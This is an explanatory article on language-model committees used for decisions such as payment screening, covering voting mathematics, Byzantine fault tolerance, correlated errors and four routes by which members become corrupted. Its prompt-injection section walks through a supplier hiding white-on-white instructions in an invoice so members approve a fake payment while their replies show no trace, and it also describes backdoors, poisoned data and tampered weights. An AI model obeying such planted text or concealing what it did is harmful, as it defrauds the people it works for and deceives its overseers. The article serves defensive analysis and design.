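# How members of a language-model committee become corrupted, and what each kind of corruption does to the group's answer

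## What a committee of language models is, and what it means for a member to be corrupted

A committee of language models is a set of model instances that all answer the same question, together with a procedure that turns their answers into one. Suppose a company uses nine of them to screen outgoing payments. Each instance receives the payment request, the supplier's invoice and the company's payment rules, and returns "approve" or "reject". If five or more approve, the money goes out. Each of the nine is a member of the committee, and the term covers everything that shapes the answer: the model, its instructions, its memory and any tools it can call. The counting procedure is the aggregation rule, here a majority vote. (With more than two options, "majority vote" usually means picking the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half the members gave it.)

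*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of models, similar to this committee, that approves or rejects changes an AI agent wants to make to a company's cloud systems, such as opening a firewall. In the paper's tests, a single reviewing model let through 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel let through 0.3%. The panel also weighted its votes and gave some members a veto, and the figures exclude ambiguous cases, so they do not isolate the effect of voting alone.

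### Why people build committees

The usual argument for a committee is that independent mistakes cancel. If each of nine members is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because at least five members must be wrong on the same request for the majority to be wrong.

Everything in that calculation depends on independence. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, explains its results with a formula for the variance of a panel's average error:

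ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

K is the number of members, ε is each member's error rate, and ρ is the error correlation, the tendency of two members to be wrong on the same questions. The variance is proportional to 1/K when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1 the bracket equals K and cancels the division, so nine members have the same variance as one. The panels in the study were near ρ = 1. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

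More varied members do somewhat better. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models, chosen to differ in size, speciality and family, and tested them on 1,560 questions. Their best label-free rule reached 76.9%, 2.0 points above the strongest member. It improves on a plain majority vote by keeping each member's full spread of answers, which added 8.4 points, and by giving reliable members more weight, which added another 5.5. Subtracting both gains leaves about 63% for the plain vote, well below the strongest member. Equal voting can therefore reduce the accuracy of a committee with several weak members even when none of them is corrupted.

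### Four families of aggregation rule

The simplest methods are votes over labels, in which each member picks from a fixed list of options and the most frequent choice wins. Weighted versions count some members' votes more than others'. Rozza and colleagues infer the weights from patterns of agreement, while *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes schemes that use the confidence each member reports, sometimes corrected for language models' general overconfidence.

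When members return numbers, such as a fraud risk from 0 to 100, the rule can take the mean or the median. The mean uses every score, so one extreme value can shift it a lot. The median is the middle score, and a single outlier barely moves it.

In a third family of methods, a further model, called a judge or synthesiser, reads the answers and either picks the best or writes a new one. This suits free text, where answers rarely match word for word and so can't be tallied. However, the result then depends on one more model. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, raises a similar objection to designs with a single leader, which an attacker can target, and instead has several evaluator models score the answers independently.

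Finally, members can discuss the question before they vote. They read one another's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and take a vote if they still disagree. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for combining judge models, describes a variant in which a final judge reads the debate and closes it. Discussion lets one member's answer change another's before the count, and the change may not be an improvement. In *SLMJury*, every debate set-up scored between 0.69 and 3.29 points below its strongest participant working alone.

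### Honest, faulty and adversarial members

An honest member answers as its designers intended. It can still be wrong.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unreliable member. A faulty member follows the procedure but gives incorrect or noisy answers because of an internal error, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial member does not follow the procedure, and may give wrong answers on purpose or send different messages to different members. Other members cannot tell the two kinds apart from the messages they receive. Lee and colleagues call both kinds "Byzantine". The label is broad in practice, since the two faulty members in their seven-member test groups were just weaker models, for instance GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside four copies of GPT-4o mini.

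How much a member's errors affect the committee's answer depends mostly on whether they are scattered or systematic. The other members can often outvote a weak model whose mistakes are scattered. A corrupted member is one whose answers are systematically misleading, whatever the cause. If an update makes a payment reviewer approve every invoice in a foreign currency, that reviewer is corrupted, even though nobody meant any harm. Lee and colleagues call such a member faulty. A reviewer that approves one supplier's invoices because the supplier planted instructions in them is also corrupted, in this case by an adversary.

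### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional algorithm for three processors by sending inconsistent information to the others. Lamport thought the result deserved more attention, so he decided to present it as a story about generals. The generals were Albanian at first, but Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and they became Byzantine in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

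In the story, several generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger. They must decide whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors, who may do anything, including telling one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to push them into a bad one. Lamport and colleagues proved how many traitors such a group can tolerate, and they suggested the majority value or the median as natural ways for a general to combine the reports he receives.

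Much of the difficulty in the Byzantine generals problem arises because every general counts the votes for himself, so a traitor can give different generals different totals. The payment committee has a single counter, and each member sends it one answer. Contradictory messages are a danger only if the members also talk to one another. In both arrangements, a designer should assume nothing about how a broken component will behave. A Byzantine member is one that may behave in any way.

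deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, apply this idea to AI systems in general. They treat an unreliable or malicious model as the equivalent of a traitorous general. Several models receive the same input, each proposes an answer or an action, and a consensus procedure lets the system act only when enough of them agree. The idea was already in circulation: Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, cite BlockAgents, a 2024 proposal for coordinating language models through a blockchain in spite of Byzantine participants.

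deVadoss and Artzt argue by analogy, and they acknowledge the analogy's weak point. The classical guarantee covers a fixed number of faulty components, and it no longer holds if one design flaw can make more than that number fail at once. Their example is the Space Shuttle, whose four primary flight computers ran the same software. One bug could have affected all four, so the engineers added a fifth computer with independently written software as a backup.

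### How language models differ from the machines of the classical theory

Lamport and colleagues stated that a majority vote among computers requires all the working processors to produce the same output whenever they receive the same input. A processor that disagrees with the rest is then broken, and the system can safely ignore it.

Honest language models do not meet this condition. The software that runs them usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same member can approve a request in one run and reject it in the next. Members that use different models also differ because each model has its own strengths. In the pool that Rozza and colleagues tested, one of the weakest models overall was the best at grade-school arithmetic problems. Whether members agree is therefore poor evidence of whether any of them is corrupted, since honest members can disagree and can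 also share a mistake.

Honest models can fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 honest members to settle on one of the whole numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and timeouts were common. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest members and no adversary, and saw agreement in 60% to 90% of runs, in batches of ten. As Anand and Pappas stress, this is consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists. A model that was merely asked to cooperate is not running that algorithm. The failure rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest current systems, because all the models in these experiments were small, and in the first study the larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%.

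Language models can also be persuaded. A classical processor applies a fixed rule to the messages it receives, but a language model takes them in as text, and an argument or warning in that text can change its answer. Berdoz and colleagues found that, with the larger model, mentioning possible Byzantine participants in the instructions lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every participant was honest. However, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language models were more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents were, and bases a confidence-weighted voting rule on that finding. Depending on the model and the message, the ability to weigh what others write can help a member reject a bad message or leave it open to a convincing one.

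### Four routes to corruption

Corruption can enter a member through its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets them, and fine-tuning adjusts them through additional training on a smaller set of examples, to suit a particular job such as reviewing invoices. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator supplies with every request), the user's question, retrieved documents, tool output and earlier conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model lastingly, while a change to the context affects only the answers the model produces while that text is there.

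Official classifications of attacks follow similar lines. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The OECD summary of that taxonomy lists poisoning, supply-chain attacks, and direct and indirect prompt injection. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, separates attacks on the weights from attacks on the context because a defence that inspects only one cannot detect an attack confined to the other. Chu also includes gradual drift, in which harmful behaviour builds up without any planted instruction or trigger.

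Most of the ways a committee member can become corrupted fall into four categories. In prompt injection, a model follows text in its input as an instruction, though the operator did not intend it to. Fine-tuning poisoning plants misleading examples in the data used to adapt a model. Tampering changes a model's weights after training, or the files that accompany them. Post-deployment degradation is a loss of quality after release that no attacker caused.

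| | Prompt injection | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Tampered weights or model files | Post-deployment degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it? | Anyone who can place text where a member will read it | Anyone who can add or alter training examples | Anyone who can alter or supply the finished file | Nobody on purpose: an update, a serving fault, accumulated context |
| What must they reach? | The context | The data set, before training | The stored or downloaded file | Nothing |
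| How many members at once? | Every member that reads the text and follows it | Every member that uses the fine-tuned model | Every member that loads the file | Every member on the same model version or service; only one if the cause is its own memory |
| Constant or conditional? | Conditional on the text being in the context | Either; a backdoor waits for its trigger | Either; a backdoor waits for its trigger | Either; sometimes only certain tasks suffer |
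| Can it be undone? | Yes, by removing the text, including any copy in memory | By retraining from a clean model on clean data | By installing a trusted copy | Often, by a rollback, a repair or a fresh context |

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Poisoned data and tampered weights can both create one, and the resulting models may behave identically. With poisoned data, the company trains the model itself, using past invoices that include some an attacker has doctored. The attacker never touches the weights, so a check that nobody has altered the file since training would find nothing wrong. With tampered weights, the company receives the finished file. Whoever prepared it may have used bad training examples or edited the weights directly, but the company has no data set to inspect and must rely on the file's origin and on tests of its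 behaviour.

The number of members that one fault affects depends on what they share. A shared dependency is something that several members rely on, such as a document, a base model or a provider, and whose failure corrupts them together. In their panel design, He and Yu assume that the failures of reviewers from one model family may be fully correlated unless there is better evidence. If all nine members of the payment committee run one model, a single altered file can corrupt nine votes. Using nine different models would remove that dependency, but all nine members would still read the supplier's invoice.

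## How much corruption a vote can withstand

A fault rarely changes the payment committee's decision if it reaches only one of the nine members, but it determines every decision if it reaches all of them. How fast the damage grows as the fault reaches more members depends mainly on how often the honest members are right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Nine members, five votes

Suppose that each honest member is right 80% of the time, on legitimate and fraudulent requests alike, and that the honest members' mistakes are independent. Five votes decide. Now let f of the nine members always vote for the wrong answer. They add nothing to the right side, so at least five of the m = 9 − f honest members must be right. The probability of that is

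Σ C(m, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to m,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of m. With three corrupted members, for instance, six honest ones remain. All six are right with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.262, and exactly five are right with probability 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 = 0.393, so the committee is right with probability 0.655.

| Members that always vote wrong | Honest members that must be right | Committee's accuracy |
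|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 0.328 |
| 5 | impossible | 0 |

The corrupted members are a minority in every row but the last. Even so, three of them make the committee less accurate than a single honest member working alone, and four make it worse than a coin toss, because the honest members also make mistakes. Nine honest members cast 7.2 right votes on average, 2.2 more than the committee needs. Each corrupted member lowers that average by 0.8, so three are enough to bring it below the number needed.

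The same reasoning gives a limit for large committees. If honest members are right with probability p, and f of N members always vote wrong, the share of right votes settles near p(1 − f/N). That share exceeds one half only if f/N is below 1 − 1/(2p). The limit is 37.5% when honest members are right 80% of the time and 17% when they are right 60% of the time. It reaches 50% only if honest members are always right. Adding honest members helps against a fixed number of corrupted ones. With three corrupted members, expanding the committee from nine to 21 brings its accuracy back to 98%, provided that whatever corrupted those three does not also corrupt the twelve new members.

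Much of the damage comes from the corrupted members being wrong every time. If three members vote by coin toss instead, the committee is right 91% of the time, compared with 66% when the same three always vote wrong.

An attacker who wants money paid out needs only members that approve every request, not members that are wrong about everything. If four members do this and 5% of requests are fraudulent, the committee stops 33% of the fraudulent requests instead of 98%. It also approves nearly all the legitimate ones, because only one of the five honest members has to agree. Overall accuracy falls from 98.0% to 96.6%, so a manager who watches only that figure would see little wrong.

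### Three limits and when each applies

The best-known limit is that a committee of 2f + 1 members can tolerate f corrupted ones. This holds if honest members are always right and one trusted program counts each vote once, because the f + 1 honest votes then outnumber the f corrupted ones. A committee of nine can therefore tolerate four. This is the case p = 1 of the calculation above. If honest members are right 80% of the time, the table shows that a committee of nine with four corrupted members is right on only a third of the requests. With more than two possible answers, the honest votes can also split, allowing a smaller corrupted bloc to win.

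A stricter limit applies when no trusted party counts the votes and the members have to reach a common decision by sending one another messages. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors.

A group of three with one traitor shows why. Member A announces its vote to B and C, who then compare what they heard. B heard "approve" from A, but C claims that A said "reject". Either C is lying about an honest A, or A told them different things, and B cannot tell which. Since A may be honest, B has to record A's vote as "approve". If A is the traitor and did tell C "reject", C has to record "reject" for the same reason, and the two honest members end up with different tallies. A fourth member supplies a second report about A and breaks the tie. For larger groups, the proof divides 3f members into three blocs of f and treats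 each bloc as a single member.

Under this limit, nine members can tolerate only two traitors, because three would require ten members. The limit matters only when members pass messages privately. If members sign their messages, nobody can misquote anyone else, and Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. The limit also disappears if a company sends every member the same transcript through one trusted program. In both cases the honest members all count the same votes, but most of those votes can still be for the wrong answer.

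When the answers are numbers, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an aggregate to any value. The mean breaks down with a single corrupted input, because a large enough number can move it anywhere. The median breaks down only when half the inputs are corrupted, which in a committee of nine means five members. The geometric median extends the median to answers made up of several numbers, such as separate scores for the supplier, the amount and the bank account. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers, and its breakdown point is also one half. Each answer in effect pulls on that point with equal strength. If the point is far from the honest answers, they all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a corrupted minority can't overcome their combined pull.

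A decision can go wrong well before the breakdown point. Suppose nine honest members give a fraudulent invoice risk scores of 62, 68, 70, 74, 75, 77, 80, 83 and 88, and the company holds any payment that scores 65 or more. Both the mean and the median are about 75. If two corrupted members report 0 in place of 77 and 83, the mean drops to 57 and the payment goes out, while the median is still 70. Two more zeros, in place of 68 and 74, bring the median down to 62, and the payment goes out under that rule as well. Four of nine is below the median's breakdown point, and the median has stayed within the range of the honest scores. It has simply moved to the bottom of that range. (The scale matters too. Between 0 and 100, one member can move the mean of nine scores by at most 11 points, so even the mean doesn't break down completely.)

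### The majority barrier

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) opens with a travel assistant that consults five services. Three follow a hidden instruction from their provider to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two notice that the hotel has too few rooms, but it wins the vote three to two. The paper then proves that no other way of counting the same five answers would reliably help, and goes on to propose that members take turns writing one answer together.

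The proof covers rules that use only the members' final answers and meet two conditions. First, it doesn't matter who cast which vote. Second, the rule favors neither answer, so if every "approve" becomes "reject" and the reverse, the committee's answer switches too. The rule may use chance, for example to break ties. For simplicity, the proof assumes that all honest members give the right answer and all corrupted members give the same wrong one.

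*The Consensus Trap* calls a rule "mostly robust" to minority corruption if it picks the right answer with probability above one half whenever fewer than half the members are corrupted. A rule is mostly robust to slight majority corruption if it picks the right answer with probability of at least one half when the corrupted members have the smallest possible majority. No rule of this kind can meet both conditions.

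1. Take a fraudulent payment. Five honest members vote "reject" and four corrupted members vote "approve". Since the corrupted are a minority, a rule with the first property must return "reject" with probability above one half.
2. Swap the labels, so that five members vote "approve" and four vote "reject". The rule treats answers alike, so it must now return "approve" with probability above one half.
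3. Now take another fraudulent payment, on which five members are corrupted and vote "approve" while four honest members vote "reject". These are the votes of step 2. The rule treats members alike, so it makes no difference that the five are now the corrupted ones.
4. The rule therefore returns "approve", the wrong answer, with probability above one half. The right answer has a probability below one half, so the rule lacks the second property.

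*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) restates May's theorem that majority voting is the only rule that meets certain fairness conditions. The barrier results from treating all voters equally when some are corrupted, and a designer can get past it by giving up one of the conditions. For example, weighted votes, or the veto that He and Yu gave to some reviewers, treat members differently, and a judge that reads the members' reasons uses more than their final answers.

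The payment committee could also make approval harder than rejection, for example by requiring seven approvals instead of five. With four members that always approve, a fraudulent payment then goes out only if at least three of the five honest members err, so the committee stops 94% of such payments instead of 33%. However, with nobody corrupted it approves only 74% of legitimate payments, and any three members that always reject can block every payment. The higher threshold may suit a company that loses far more from a fraud than from a delay. It would be a poor choice for a committee that answers medical questions, where neither answer is safe by default.

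### What happens when honest members err together

The case for large committees goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two answers, voting independently, and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. The majority's accuracy then rises toward certainty as N grows. Condorcet used this to argue that a decision is more likely to be right when more people take part, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020). *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer mistakes with such voters when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If the voters differ in ability, the best rule weights each vote by the voter's accuracy, a result *Consensus learning* (2024) attributes to Nitzan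 and Paroush.

When members are right more than half the time, adding members quickly makes a wrong majority less likely. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper bound of exp(−2N(p − ½)²) on the chance of a wrong majority among N members who are each right with probability p. For 51 members that are right 80% of the time, the bound is about one in 10,000. When members are right less than half the time, each additional voter makes a wrong majority more likely. Corruption above the 37.5% limit has the same effect, because it brings the average member's accuracy below one half.

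All of this requires independence. A common way to measure its loss is the effective number of votes: the number n of independent members whose average error would have the same variance as that of the N correlated ones. With r for the error correlation between two members, the variance formula from *SLMJury* gives

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

Nine members with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent ones. Adding more members of the same kind raises n toward 1/r, here about 3.3, but never above it.

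The effective number describes how precisely an average estimates the members' error, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that even this reading is exact only when all members have equal error variances. It doesn't determine how often a vote is right. Suppose that on a random 30% of questions all nine members give one identical answer, and on the rest they err independently. Then r is 0.3 and the vote is right 92.6% of the time. If r is 0.3 because questions vary in difficulty, so that honest members do well together on some and badly together on others, the figure can be 86.1%. (This takes each question's success rate from a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.8.)

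The second version is probably closer to how language models behave, and adding members that always vote wrong gives the following.

| Members that always vote wrong | Accuracy with independent honest members | Accuracy with r = 0.3 from varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.519 |

Two corrupted members are enough to make a committee with correlated members less accurate than a single honest member, whereas it takes three when members are independent. The correlated members' shared mistakes leave little margin to absorb corrupted votes. Correlation improves accuracy in the last two rows, where three or four members are corrupted, because the honest members then have to be right almost unanimously, and members that succeed and fail together are unanimous more often. Even so, an accuracy of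 52% is useless for deciding payments.

A better rule can't fully repair this. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each member's error as the result of a hidden score, part of which all members share and part of which is the member's own. With infinitely many members, the members' own parts average out and the shared part does not, so even the best possible rule keeps an error rate above zero. For members that are right 80% of the time, with hidden scores correlated at 0.3, their formula gives about 6%. (The correlation between hidden scores is a different quantity from r, and usually a larger one.)

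### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on HuggingFace, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, it measures how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the other questions avoids counting two good models as similar just because both are usually right.

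When two models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly all pairs agreed more often than random choice would produce. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

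Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and compared the ratings with human ones for the 450 pairs they had labelled by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings were again strongly correlated with one another, although such ratings are partly subjective.

A random-choice baseline underestimates how often unrelated models would pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to a committee, since the votes concentrate on one wrong answer either way.

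Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the effect on an actual vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, which had no internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest 0.577. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, which is above the average member (0.746) but below each of the four best. If 15 members each had that average accuracy and erred independently, their vote would score about 0.98, so weak members alone don't explain the shortfall. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

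On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of the shared failures were unavoidable, because several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received or a ruling more recent than their training data. An operator needs a set of questions with known answers to find out which model is best, and a company without such a set might reasonably prefer the vote.

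Other studies estimate r directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where the nine erred independently, the vote was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The task probably exaggerates how often models err together, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which those people disagreed, so a model could be marked wrong for siding with a large minority. But the effective number of votes was also about two when the models picked the better of two responses, a task with a different kind of label.

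Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used more recent models, again as judges of which response is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as judges from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07.

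Using models from several companies therefore adds less independence than one might expect, though it may still add some. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Small models add more independence but make more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to the six leading models, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 0.900 to 0.915. The three-company panel was more accurate, at 0.933, even though its effective number was 1.4.

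A committee made of nine runs of one model is the cheapest kind and the most correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 between runs of the same model. The runs never communicated, but they tended to get the same questions wrong because those questions were hard for that model. Adding runs made the vote settle on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it was correct. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning. The two that reasoned first had less correlated runs and gained more from voting (7.2 and 2.8 percentage points when going from one run to 30), so the highest correlations may not apply to current reasoning models.

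Pairwise correlation also understates how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found that all 15 failed on about 3% of the questions in each set, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise figures. These estimates rest on only 16 such questions in one set and 6 in the other. The table below lists the estimates of r, and the last column gives the effective number calculated from each.

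| Study | Members and task | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families, relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open-weight models, choosing the better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 companies, same task | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations, product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
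| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 small models from 5 developers, mathematics, science and general knowledge | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 15 leading models, the harder of its two question sets | 0.38 | 2.4 |

Numerical answers are no more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A median protects against a few extreme values, but not against an error that most members share. If eight of nine honest members underestimate a risk for the same reason, the median will underestimate it too.

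### Why a count cannot separate shared error from corruption

Correlated honest error and coordinated corruption both put many votes on one wrong answer. Honest members err together where a question is hard for models of their kind, or where one wrong option is especially tempting. A company can estimate the size of this problem in advance by testing the committee on questions with known answers. In coordinated corruption, an attacker chooses the wrong answer and the questions it affects, such as those about one supplier's invoices. The same test will miss this corruption if it depends on a trigger that the test questions lack.

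Suppose the payment committee approves a request by seven votes to two. The request may be legitimate, with two honest members mistaken. It may be a forgery that fooled seven honest members in the same way. Or five members may have followed an instruction hidden in the invoice while two honest members approved the request by mistake. The vote count is the same in all three cases. The proof of the majority barrier relies on the same fact, since it swaps the honest and corrupted members without changing the votes.

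Frequent unanimous votes are normal among honest members whose errors are correlated, so they don't by themselves show corruption. Nine members that are each right 80% of the time would all be right on only 13% of requests if they were independent, but on 42% if varying difficulty gave them a correlation of r = 0.3. Correlation also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. In Kohli's experiment, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, when independent voting would have made them right 99.99% of the time.

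A rise in the measured correlation is also not a dependable sign of corruption. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. When errors are concentrated, the average correlation across the whole panel can fall because the affected judges now differ from the rest, even as the majority's decisions become less reliable. Four corrupted reviewers out of nine could produce this pattern.

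To tell the two apart, a company needs information that the votes don't contain. It can ask the members for their reasons, check which of them read the same document or run on the same base model, and group the votes by supplier before counting them. It can also remove the supplier's free-text notes from the invoice and run the vote again. If five approvals turn into rejections, the notes probably caused the approvals, but someone still has to read them to see whether they contained a planted instruction or a genuine explanation.

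## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a member reads

An attacker can carry out prompt injection just by putting text where a member will read it, without access to the model, its training data or the company's computers. A supplier can always do this because the payment committee has to read the invoice.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A payment database can receive the command "find this supplier" and the supplier's name through separate channels, so nothing in the name can change the command. A language model receives commands and data through a single channel. Before each answer, the company's program joins the system prompt, the payment rules, the request and the invoice text into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any of these tokens can influence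 the model's answer.

The program adds markers to show where the operator's text ends and the invoice begins, but the markers are tokens too. Developers train models to give the operator's text more weight, but this produces a strong tendency that the software doesn't enforce. Text in an invoice can weaken that tendency, for example by imitating the layout of a system message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was to imitate the model's own reasoning.

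A model can't avoid prompt injection by ignoring every instruction in a document, because some are legitimate. An invoice states how much to pay, to which account and by what date, and a reviewer that ignored all of this would be useless. Whether a sentence is information or an illegitimate command depends on what it means and who wrote it, and the model has to infer both from the text.

### From an invoice to a changed vote

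Suppose a supplier wants the committee to approve an invoice for goods it never delivered.

1. The supplier adds a sentence addressed to automated reviewers, perhaps in white letters on a white background, where the company's staff won't notice it.
2. The company's software extracts the text of the file. Color and size disappear, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other line.
3. The program copies the text into the input of every member that reviews the invoice.
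4. Each member computes its answer. One that resists the sentence judges the invoice on its merits and probably rejects it. One that follows the sentence returns "approve", often with a plausible reason.
5. The program counts the approvals, including those that the hidden sentence caused.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested the first four steps on a simple agent. They put a command in an invisible part of a web page and asked the agent to summarize the page. The agent followed the command in at least 90% of 50 trials. Listing prohibitions in the system prompt made almost no difference, but also specifying how the agent should respond reduced the rate to 4% or less.

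The member's answer may give no hint of the injection. In most scenarios of the competition, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply showed no trace of it. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and then gave its user an innocent-looking summary of the inbox.

This is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in material the member processes for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a dishonest employee who types the instruction into the payment request. Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalizing the distinction. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake and colleagues, is the usual reference for indirect injection.

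Either kind normally corrupts a member for only one request, so testing it with clean invoices won't reveal the problem. But if a member saves notes for later use, and one of them is "this supplier is pre-approved", the injection can affect requests long after the member read the invoice.

### How often injection works

The competition provides the broadest evidence, with about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. However, the rates include every failed attempt, and an attacker needs only one success. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

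Those models date from 2025, and developers have since reported lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for two earlier Claude models. "Within 15 attempts" means at least one of 15 attempts works.

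| Model | Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
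| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
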